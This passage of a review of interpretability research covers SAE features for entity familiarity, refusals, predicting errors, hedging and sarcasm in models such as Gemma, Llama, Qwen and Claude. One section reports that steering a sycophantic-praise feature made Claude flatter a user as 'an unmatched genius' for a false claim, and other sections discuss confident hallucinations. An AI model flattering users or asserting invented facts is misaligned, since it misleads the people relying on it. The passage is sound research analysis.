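A head copies from each token in proportion to its attention weight, a share between 0 and 1. The model computes this weight by comparing a vector from the end of the prompt, the query, with a vector from each earlier token, the key. The later heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Steering the last token of a known name with the unknown-entity feature changed that token's key, and the heads then gave the name less weight. Steering an unknown name with the known-entity feature had the opposite effect.

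For this experiment, the researchers steered Gemma at a strength of 100, about a quarter or a fifth of the strength used for refusals. They compared each feature with ten random ones. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one of the ten in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random ones.

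These results make it plausible that the features help control whether the model looks up facts about a name. Calling this self-knowledge is a further step. *Do I Know This Entity?* states in its conference abstract that the findings show "that models can have self-knowledge", but the full paper states only that they suggest models "might" have it. The more cautious wording fits better, because a feature for familiar names would produce all of these results even if the model had no estimate of whether it could answer a particular question.

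### Doubt or missing information?

Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers. They used Gemma 2B IT, an instruction-tuned model from the generation before Gemma 2, and removed the questions it refused. They then compared SAE features between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, measuring the features at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. As before, they scored each feature on every entity type and chose the one whose lowest score was highest, this time using the t-statistic as the score. They left out basketball players because the model refused nearly all of those questions.

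On new questions, the chosen feature had an AUROC of 0.732. Ferrando and colleagues called it the "unknown" feature because of the examples that activate it most, which include news sentences about a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", a patient whose condition the police had not disclosed, and a shooting "for reasons unknown". The feature also promotes words related to the unknown.

These sentences describe information that the journalist or the public lacks, and they don't show whether the model doubts its own answer. The feature might represent the topic of missing information, and it might activate on the model's errors only because questions about obscure films and songs somehow resemble that topic. But a question about who directed a film does not mention missing information, so the feature must respond to something besides the subject of the text.

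Two kinds of question would help to decide whether a feature represents the model's own doubt or the topic of missing information. The first kind is about missing information but has an answer the model knows, such as the name the press gave to the unidentified man who hijacked an American airliner in 1971 and vanished (D. B. Cooper). The second kind is about a documented fact the model doesn't know, such as an obscure player's birthplace. A feature for the model's own doubt should be active only on the second kind, and a feature for the topic only on the first. A feature active on both might represent missing information in general, whoever lacks it. It would then be unreliable for detecting wrong answers in a conversation about unsolved crimes, because it could also be active when the model answers correctly.

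The test should also include pairs of questions about the same famous entity, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. Otherwise the feature could pass the test by responding to unfamiliar names. All the evidence about this feature is correlational. Reducing its strength on plain questions would show whether it affects the model's answers.

### A refusal that is on by default

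In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its steps. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features approximate the calculations of the feed-forward networks. This let them estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the activation of others on a given prompt.

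When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised that it could find no record of him. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant were enough to activate this group, so it is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names activated it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the group, and the model replied "Basketball".

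An invented formula shows how this works. Let u be the strength of the unfamiliar-name features and k the strength of the known-entity features, and suppose that the "can't answer" group has strength

c = ReLU(3 + u − 2k)

where 3 is the default. For Batkin, u = 1 and k = 0, so c = 4 and the model refuses. For Jordan, u = 0 and k = 2, so c = 0 and the model answers.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the relevant fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, and it named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. In the formula, k = 1.5 would be enough to bring c to zero. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became stronger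 and the model eventually refused. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the known-answer features were inactive and the model said it could not confidently name a paper, but activating those features made it invent one.

Other interventions gave more mixed results. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt produced a seemingly random sport, as expected. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt only sometimes led to words such as "Hypothetical". Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, whereas Ferrando and colleagues got Gemma to refuse almost always. In general, the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. They also leave open whether the mechanism involves any deeper awareness of what the model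 knows or just a guess based on how familiar the name is. Such a guess would explain the Karpathy error.

### When answering is the default

Not every model refuses by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested three small models on 784 questions, including questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3 1.7B refused 147 questions, all of them about the later events. It refused none of the obscure older questions, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals seem to depend more on whether the question contains a recent date than on whether the model knows the answer.

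Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 per cent of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, so it behaves more like Claude. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which behaviour is the default. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had been answering confidently but wrongly. Google's report on Gemma 2 also mentions training data meant to reduce hallucinations by encouraging refusals, but Kazei found nothing similar in the published account of Qwen3.

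Kazei also found an SAE feature, number 2191, that was active on every refusal by Qwen3 1.7B. It promotes the word "as", and nearly all of the model's refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff". The feature was also active on 49 per cent of the 402 wrong answers, so only 43 per cent of the wrong answers and refusals on which it was active were refusals. Adding its direction made the model's most likely first word a refusal opening on all 30 questions tested, but the model often went on to answer. In a sweep with a linear probe's direction, adding it at 0.9 times the activation's length produced refusal openings on 97 per cent of the questions that the model had answered wrongly, but only 30 per cent of the full responses were refusals. Forcing the response to start with the same words, without changing the activations, had about the same result.

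These directions therefore seem to control how the answer begins. Pushing the other way turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers, so refusing had rarely kept the model from giving a correct answer. Tests that identify refusals by stock phrases can also overcount them, since a response can open with such a phrase and still give an answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a push toward refusal along that model's own probe direction, at 0.92 times the activation's length, turned 40 per cent of wrong answers into full refusals. Random directions did so for 3 to 20 per cent across the strengths tested. The effect is real, but much smaller than the near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues reported with larger pushes, different questions and a phrase-matching count.

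Kazei searched all 32,768 features of the Qwen SAE for one that marks invented answers and found only features for topics, phrasing and formatting. This fits a model that answers by default, because such a model would invent an answer in the same way it gives a correct one, but without knowing the fact. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes more specific features, two linked to wrong numbers and two to mistaken names. These features could respond to any number or name, so it is important to compare how they respond to wrong answers and to correct answers that also contain numbers or names.

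### Recalling something and being right

If a familiar name can lead a model to invent an answer, the model's internal activity during some errors should look much like its activity when it knows the answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,293 factual prompts. For example, a model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago can use that association both when it correctly says he studied there and when it wrongly says he was born there.

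They sorted errors by how much the model had relied on the subject's name. For each prompt, they blocked attention from the name and measured how far the model's predictions changed. If an error changed more than the average correct answer did, they classed it as driven by an association with the subject, and otherwise as detached from it. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 errors of the associated kind and 7,381 of the detached kind. They then trained separate probes to tell each kind from correct answers:

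| Signal (Llama 3 8B) | AUROC, detached errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral 7B gave similar results, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the probe. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Part of the contrast comes from how they defined the groups, since errors with a weak link to the name would necessarily differ from correct answers in the strength of that link. But they got the same pattern when they disrupted the activations at the name and at the end of the prompt, a test they had not used to sort the answers.

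An overall score can hide this weakness. Only 16 per cent of all errors were associated errors, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.69 on those and 0.93 on the other kind would score 0.89 overall. But associated errors made up around 29 per cent of errors about the most popular third of subjects, which people are more likely to ask about.

The same difference limited attempts to train the model to refuse. After training on detached errors, Llama refused 82 per cent of new questions that produced detached errors but only 28 per cent of those that produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33 per cent of new questions that produced associated errors.

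Cheang and colleagues measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. This measure uses nothing from inside the model, yet its score in the table is within 0.06 of the probe's on detached errors. A feature or probe that predicts ordinary factual errors may therefore be responding largely to the subject's popularity.

### Predicting errors from the question

Larger models give somewhat better evidence that activations contain information beyond the question's wording. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the activation at the end of each question, before the model answered. Using TriviaQA, a broad trivia dataset, they computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations for questions the model got right and those it got wrong. They then applied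 that direction to other kinds of question.

They compared it with two baselines. One was a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate model, and the other was the confidence the model stated when asked. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Questions | Direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
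| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

In the other five models, the text classifier beat the direction on TriviaQA itself, but the direction transferred better to new kinds of factual question. The direction therefore captures something about the model's chances of answering correctly that the classifier did not learn from the wording. On mathematical word problems, the direction did little or no better than chance in every model, with AUROCs from 0.499 to 0.601, so it does not measure a general expectation of being right.

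When models answered "I don't know", their activations usually lay at the low end of the direction, below those for wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction represents confidence. It might instead represent how famous the subject is, which neither baseline measures directly. In Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Some of the highest-scoring wrong answers also concerned well-known people, including A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model got wrong by ten years.

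Kazei compared probes with several classifiers that used only the question's text and, in some cases, its subject area or expected difficulty. On the 784 questions, the probe on Qwen3 1.7B's activations was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. On the obscure older questions alone, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the gain was 4.4 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3 4B is larger than the Llama model and its gain was only 5.8 points. When Kazei applied the Llama probe to different datasets, it kept about 81 per cent of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. A result from one family of models may therefore be weak evidence about another.

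The gain from activations also depends on what other information is available. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared activations with signals from the model's output. Adding activations to those signals raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.0016 and 0.0040 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database. For Qwen, knowing which identifier the answer contained was enough for an AUROC of 0.983 on the database task, which left little for activations to add.

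Once a model has begun to reason, its activations can reflect the particular attempt as well as the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test on Ouro, a model that runs its layers repeatedly. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The test included only 45 wrong answers, and a language model trained to read the visible text predicted correctness about as well across questions. But some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, where the subject's fame and the problem's difficulty could not explain it.

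## Are there features for hedged language, and do they match what the model knows?

Users can't read a model's activations, so they have to judge its certainty from its words. Linguists call expressions such as "probably" and "I think" hedges. George Lakoff argued in 1973 that many concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges can make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Later linguists treated hedges as signals of how committed a speaker is to a claim, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) explain in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*.

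People also hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that speakers hedge to be polite, to defer to someone of higher status and to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. Someone can say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" without any doubt that you did. Hedges are also imprecise, since people use "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent. Language models learn from text in which people hedge for all these reasons, so a feature for verbal uncertainty, the doubt that a text expresses in words, won't necessarily match the model's chance of being right.

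### Sure or unsure, right or wrong

An answer can be hedged or unhedged and right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how common each one is. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing, such as the name of the chief whose tribe the question asked for. Leaving out refusals and requests for clarification, their percentages imply these counts:

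| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | 579 | 390 |
| Hedged | 72 | 128 |

The 390 unhedged wrong answers are confident hallucinations and make up three-quarters of all errors. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 per cent compared with 40 per cent), but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. The right answers include lucky guesses, so the table compares wording with correctness and only indirectly with what the models knew.

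Older models hedged even less. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) found that, with an ordinary prompt, the Gemini and GPT models it tested never hedged, even on questions where repeated sampling gave contradictory answers. When the prompt asked the models to hedge, they sometimes did, but their hedges were only weakly related to how consistent their answers were.

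Hedges can be more informative than this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took claims that a Qwen model presented as its own knowledge and grouped them by how certain their wording was. Accuracy was 80 per cent for claims worded as certain, 42 per cent for "likely" and 28 per cent for "possibly". But two-thirds of the claims had no wording that expressed certainty or doubt, and 59 per cent of those were correct.

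### A direction for verbal uncertainty

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. They prompted the models to hedge when uncertain. A larger Llama model then scored each answer from 0 (no doubt) to 1 (complete doubt), and the researchers averaged the scores of several answers to each question.

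Each layer has its own direction, which is the difference between the mean activations for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring questions, scaled to length 1. The activations come from the last token of each question, before the model has written anything. From the middle layers onwards, the directions from the three datasets were similar.

The groups differ in more than hedging. Questions that get doubtful answers are probably also more obscure, so the difference of means may partly reflect that obscurity. Many of the doubtful answers are probably also refusals. The scoring instructions gave a refusal the maximum score of 1, while an example beginning "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scored only 0.4. For the experiments on reducing hallucinations, Ji and colleagues used questions whose answers averaged at least 0.9, which a model could hardly reach without refusing nearly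 every time.

They compared verbal uncertainty with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers disagree. The model answers a question ten times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Entropy measures internal uncertainty only indirectly, and it misses errors that a model repeats every time, like the one Liang and colleagues found in a small Qwen model.

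Ji and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict hallucinations from semantic entropy, verbal uncertainty or both. The last three columns of this table are AUROCs:

| Model and questions | Correlation of the two measures | Semantic entropy | Verbal uncertainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.38 | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
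| Llama, PopQA | 0.05 | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.46 | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.24 | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 0.15 | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.31 | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.08 | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

The low correlations on PopQA exaggerate the mismatch between wording and knowledge. A model that refuses to answer a question all ten times has high verbal uncertainty but zero entropy, because its refusals all mean the same thing. Llama refused all ten times on 31 per cent of PopQA questions but only 1.4 per cent of TriviaQA questions. Ji and colleagues recognise that these cases are an artefact of using entropy, since the wording is appropriate when a model consistently declines to guess.

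Ji and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy predicts hallucinations better than semantic entropy alone. Adding verbal uncertainty helped in every row of their results, but by less than 0.01 for Llama on two of the datasets. In the row with the largest gain, Qwen on PopQA, verbal uncertainty alone did just as well as the two measures combined. The classifier also weighted each measure separately, so its success doesn't show that the mismatch is what predicts hallucinations. Refusals may explain part of the gain. The study counted every refusal as free of hallucination, and Qwen refused 37 per cent of PopQA questions, so a measure that predicts refusals would score well there.

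### Steering the wording

Adding the direction to the activations made all three models express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A direction from TriviaQA had the same effect on the other two datasets. To check that the results didn't depend on the model that scored the answers, Ji and colleagues built another direction by measuring how similar answers were to a list of stock phrases. This direction also increased expressed doubt, although the list mixed hedges such as "This is just an educated guess" with refusals such as "I simply don't know".

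In one example, Llama correctly named the Harlem River as the third river around Manhattan when it was not steered. With weak steering, its answer still named the river but expressed uncertainty. With strong steering, the answer included a statement that it was unable to verify the name. Steering along this direction can therefore produce hedges as well as refusals, even when the model's original answer is correct.

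Ji and colleagues used this to reduce confident hallucinations. When their classifier predicted one, they steered the model by an amount that depended on how far semantic entropy exceeded verbal uncertainty, with both scaled from 0 to 1. Averaged over the three datasets, confident hallucinations by Llama 3.1 8B fell from 32.4 to 22.3 per cent of answers. Correct answers fell from 48.5 to 46.4 per cent, and refusals rose from 19.1 to 27.9 per cent.

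Most of the 10.1-point reduction came from refusals. Wrong answers of any kind, hedged or not, fell by 6.7 points, and the other 3.4 points came from wrong answers that the model still gave but now hedged. As a control, the researchers steered with random vectors in the same cases. This lowered confident hallucinations on TriviaQA from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent, nearly as far as the 19.0 per cent with the real direction. The real direction had a clearer advantage on NQ-Open, where it lowered the rate from 40.2 to 26.2 per cent, while random vectors lowered it to 35.2 per cent.

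### Features for "might" and "could"

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied individual features in Qwen3 4B using 450 short stories about an object in one of several places. In some stories, the clues leave only one possible place, and the model should say, for example, that a pencil "is" in the blue box. In the others, two places remain possible, and the model should say "might" or "could". It sounded certain in 14 per cent of the stories where it should have hedged, not counting answers that only listed the options or repeated the clues.

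Mazzaccara and colleagues took features from transcoders, which are related to SAEs, and measured how differently each feature behaved in the two kinds of story. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their typical standard deviation. For the 500 most selective features, they estimated how strongly each one pushed the output towards "might" and "could" and away from "is" and "did". They averaged each feature's rank on the two measures, excluded features that pushed in the wrong direction, and kept the top 20 for uncertainty.

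Ablating these 20 features on stories where the model had hedged correctly lowered its accuracy from 99 to 0 per cent. Ablating random features or the top 20 features for certainty had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that Qwen sounds certain by default and that a small group of features overrides this. When they multiplied the uncertainty features by 2.5 in 34 cases where the model had wrongly sounded certain, it hedged correctly in 32.

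Some of this is unsurprising because the researchers chose features that promote "might" and "could", so removing them should make those words less likely. Many of the influential features also have Neuronpedia labels such as "variations of could" and "May/may". Tests on other forms of expression are more informative. When the prompt asked for "I don't know" instead of a hedge, tripling the same features corrected 30 of 82 overconfident answers. It also raised accuracy on the uncertain stories from 44 to 57 per cent in Italian and from 64 to 71 per cent in Chinese, so the features do more than promote particular English words. However, the researchers applied this intervention only to errors, so accuracy could not fall. When the model had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings dropped below 5.

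These stories also differ from tests of doubt about a fact, because "might" is the correct answer when the clues leave two boxes. The features may therefore represent what the clues leave possible, with no connection to the model's chance of being wrong.

### Probable and improbable events

Mazzaccara and colleagues next used 70 questions about probable everyday actions, such as whether someone could start a fire using kindling, and 70 about improbable ones, such as whether someone could chop a carrot using a sword. They clamped the 20 features at one to five times the strength they normally had in the stories, and Claude Haiku rated how certain each answer sounded.

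On the probable items, some answers moved from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain" at normal strength, and raising the strength had no further effect. Answers rated "very certain" stayed that way. On the improbable items, the effect grew with strength, and some answers became "very uncertain".

This asymmetry supports the view that the features' effect depends on the content of the question. If they simply inserted a hedge wherever grammar allowed one, the two groups should have changed in much the same way. But the asymmetry doesn't show that the features represent how plausible an event is, because the same intervention can have different effects on different starting probabilities. For example, a hypothetical model might have a 10 per cent chance of hedging on an improbable item and a 0.1 per cent chance on a probable one. Multiplying the odds of hedging by about 150 would raise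 the first chance to 94 per cent but the second to only 13 per cent. A fairer comparison would match the items by how likely the model was to hedge before the intervention.

The result is also weak evidence about whether the features match what the model knows. Chopping a carrot with a sword is odd but certainly possible. With the features clamped, the model described the scene as "unusual and impractical" instead of saying "it's certainly possible", which comments on the event rather than expressing doubt about the answer.

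### Stated confidence and accuracy

Numerical ratings make it easier to compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated from 0 to 100. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55 per cent of the variance on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85 per cent, but the cosine between their directions stayed below 0.04.

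Miao and Ungar conclude that the model stores the two kinds of information separately and fails to use the first when it states its confidence. A low cosine between probes is limited evidence for this, since a probe and a difference of means for the same property can also be almost perpendicular. They also compared groups of ten directions for each property and found them about as far apart as random groups, which is stronger support. But when they used differences of means instead, the relationship depended on the prompt. The cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response.

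*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, ratings on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher. When the predictor was instead the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14.

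A model that withholds answers whenever its confidence is low would produce a gap like this even if its confidence reflected only the evidence for the answer. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model withheld an answer, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction for stated confidence also changed whether the model later stood by its answer.

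### Confidence in seven languages

Terranova and colleagues compared internal and verbal measures of models' confidence with how people interpret hedges. They tested 23 models on multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. The internal measures were the probability of the chosen letter and the agreement among ten sampled answers. For the verbal measures, the models stated their confidence as either a hedge or a percentage. The researchers converted the hedges into numbers using the probability ranges that native speakers had given for similar hedges.

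They scored each measure by its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. Answer probabilities had the smallest error, followed by agreement among samples and then hedges, while stated percentages had the largest. But asking for a hedge also changed the internal measure. The error of the answer probabilities was 0.11 when the model gave only a letter and 0.28 when it also had to write a hedge after seeing examples. A study that measures internal uncertainty with one prompt and hedging with another may therefore be comparing different states of the model.

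But when the models had to write their own answers, the average probability of the answer's tokens had a higher error than hedges did (0.54 compared with 0.49). Neither was much use for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56. Terranova and colleagues note that token probabilities in free text partly reflect how predictable the wording is, so they aren't a dependable measure of what a model knows.

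Speakers of different languages also read hedges differently. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the least certain expressions than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to the most certain. Some of this variation may come from the expressions themselves, because GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set for each language. Even so, if a feature makes a model hedge in both Italian and Japanese, the hedges may not convey the same amount of doubt to readers of each language.

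### Changing knowledge and wording separately

To find out whether a feature tracks the model's knowledge or its wording, researchers would need to vary each while keeping the other fixed. To vary knowledge, they could pick a question the model can't answer, tell it to reply with a name only, and record the feature's activation at the end of the question. They could then train the model briefly on the missing fact and measure again with the same prompt. Training another copy on unrelated facts would show how much the activation changes from training alone. To vary wording, they could take a question the model answers reliably and compare the feature's activation on a plain reply, "Canberra", with its activation on "I think it's Canberra".

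| Change | Feature for hedged wording | Feature for internal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns the answer, and the wording stays the same | No change | Weaker |
| The reply becomes hedged, and the model's knowledge stays the same | Stronger | No change |

A feature that changes in both cases mixes the two properties, or represents something they share.

Parts of this test have been done for numerical confidence. Miao and Ungar built a steering direction by comparing high and low stated confidence on the same question, which kept the question's difficulty fixed. On TriviaQA, steering with this direction could lower Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence from 48 per cent to 18 or raise it to 88. But they got the different ratings by adding notes to the prompt that called for different levels of confidence, so the direction may partly represent the instruction. *How do LLMs Compute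 Verbal Confidence* (2026) controlled the wording of the answers instead. A check with another model found no hedges in the answers, yet adding a confidence direction just after the answer still shifted the rating. That direction can't depend on hedges in the answer, but the experiment varied only the confidence the model stated, not what it knew.

The direction that Ji and colleagues found has passed only part of the reverse test. Steering along it changed Llama's wording when the model already had the right answer, as with the Harlem River. The researchers did not test whether the activation moves along that direction when a model learns a fact but words its reply the same way. A simpler first step would be to repeat their measurements with a prompt that forbids hedges and refusals. If the activations still separated the same questions, the direction would be tracking something about the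 questions or the model's knowledge of them, not just the wording of the upcoming reply.

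## Are there features for sarcasm and irony?

In verbal irony, a speaker means something different from the literal meaning of the words, often the opposite. For example, a passer-by who says "Nice parking" about a car left across two spaces is criticising the driver. Sarcasm is mockery or criticism, which speakers often express through irony, but each can occur without the other. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour is being ironic but mocks nobody. "I do like drivers who use their indicators", said as a car cuts in without signalling, is sarcastic even though the speaker means every word. People also call situations ironic, such as a fire station burning down, though nobody may have said anything.

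A model can detect the irony in "Nice parking" only by combining the remark with information about the car. A feature that responds to the word "irony", like the one in GPT-2 Small, does not combine the two.

### Mock praise in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues show one sarcasm feature, 34M/19415708, from their largest SAE, labeled "sarcastic praise". Its top-activating examples include an internet comment telling someone that their talent "is wasted here", a request for "more of your amazing market insight", and a line apparently from film dialogue, "Your brain is so big that it sticks out from your ears!"

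The examples are convincing as mock praise, but they cover a small part of sarcasm. They all ridicule somebody's intelligence or judgement, usually by addressing the person directly. None is deadpan or complains about a situation, as in "Great, another delay". The feature could represent sarcasm in general, with mock compliments as its strongest cases, or only mock compliments, or hostile remarks about how clever someone is, including sincere ones. Larger SAEs tend to have narrower features, so a feature for mock compliments alone seems more likely than one for sarcasm in general, but the top examples aren't enough to tell which is right.

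The same SAEs contain features for other kinds of extravagant praise. Feature 1M/847723, for sycophantic praise, is active on flattery such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". Another has the label "Obviously exaggerated positive descriptions of things", especially in advertisements. A sycophantic compliment and a sarcastic one can use identical words, so a feature that separates them could be tracking what the speaker means, but it could also be tracking only the setting. In the published examples, the flatterers address emperors and masters, while many of the mockers are arguing on internet forums.

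The researchers present the sarcastic and sycophantic features together and state that "these features are causal", but their example steers only the feature for sycophantic praise. In it, a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, the model replies that the saying is old and well known. With the sycophantic praise feature clamped at five times its maximum, the model calls the user "an unmatched genius". The appendix lists the sarcastic feature as "Insincere or sarcastic praise", among features related to bias and misinformation, and gives no steering result for it.

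Steering with the sarcasm feature in the same way might not be informative anyway, because it could produce almost the same text as the sycophantic output. Many readers would take "I am humbled in your presence", from that output, as sarcasm if they didn't know how the researchers had produced it. A more useful test would be to clamp the sarcasm feature while the model reads an ambiguous compliment, then ask the model whether the speaker admires the person.

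### A Gemma feature labelled "irony or sarcasm"

Neuronpedia lists a feature in Gemma 2 9B, number 106230, that GPT-4o mini labeled "instances of irony or sarcasm". It comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 131,000 units, trained on the residual stream at layer 20, roughly halfway through the model. If the label is accurate, the feature responds to ironic remarks themselves, not to words people use to discuss irony.

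The label is the only evidence for this, and it may be misleading. A model that labels a set of bitter complaints might call them sarcastic even if what they share is bitterness. "Irony" could also refer to situations, in which case many of the passages might contain the word "ironically" but no sarcastic remark. To tell which explanation is right, a person would need to read passages that activate the feature weakly as well as those that activate it strongly, because a feature for complaints might respond most to sarcastic complaints and less to plain ones.

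The feature is active on 0.056 per cent of tokens. In the site's sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, that would be about 1,760 tokens, in at most about 7 per cent of the passages. A sarcasm feature could be this rare, but so are many features for other things.

The tokens the feature promotes don't clarify its meaning either. The top tokens are fragments of computer code, such as "yntaxException" and "AddTagHelper", and the most recognisable word it suppresses is "deals". Because the promoted tokens form no coherent set, the feature would probably fail Liu and Deng's test. Failure would count against it being a feature for the vocabulary of irony, but wouldn't show whether it is a feature for interpreting remarks or has no clear meaning, since either kind could fail.

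### Minimal pairs for pragmatics

Linguists study irony as part of pragmatics, the field concerned with how context and a speaker's intentions affect meaning. The broadest SAE study of pragmatics, *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025), looked in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B for features that correspond to 145 linguistic phenomena in English or Chinese. The list includes hyperbole, euphemism, metaphor, politeness and Chinese rhetorical questions, but not irony or sarcasm.

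For each phenomenon, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and made a small edit to each one to remove it. To test for "be" as a linking verb, for example, they paired "My grandmother was a nurse" with "My grandmother worked as a nurse". They then calculated two probabilities for each SAE feature:

- The probability of sufficiency is the share of pairs in which the feature is active on the original sentence, out of those in which it is inactive on the edited one.
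- The probability of necessity is the share of pairs in which the feature is inactive on the edited sentence, out of those in which it is active on the original.

Suppose a feature is active on 42 of the 50 originals and on the edited versions of 6 of those 42, but on no other edited sentences. Its probability of sufficiency is then 36/44, or 0.82, and its probability of necessity is 36/42, or 0.86. Jing and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.84, the Feature Representation Confidence. Although its parts have causal names, the score measures how the feature's activity changes with the text and involves no intervention on the model.

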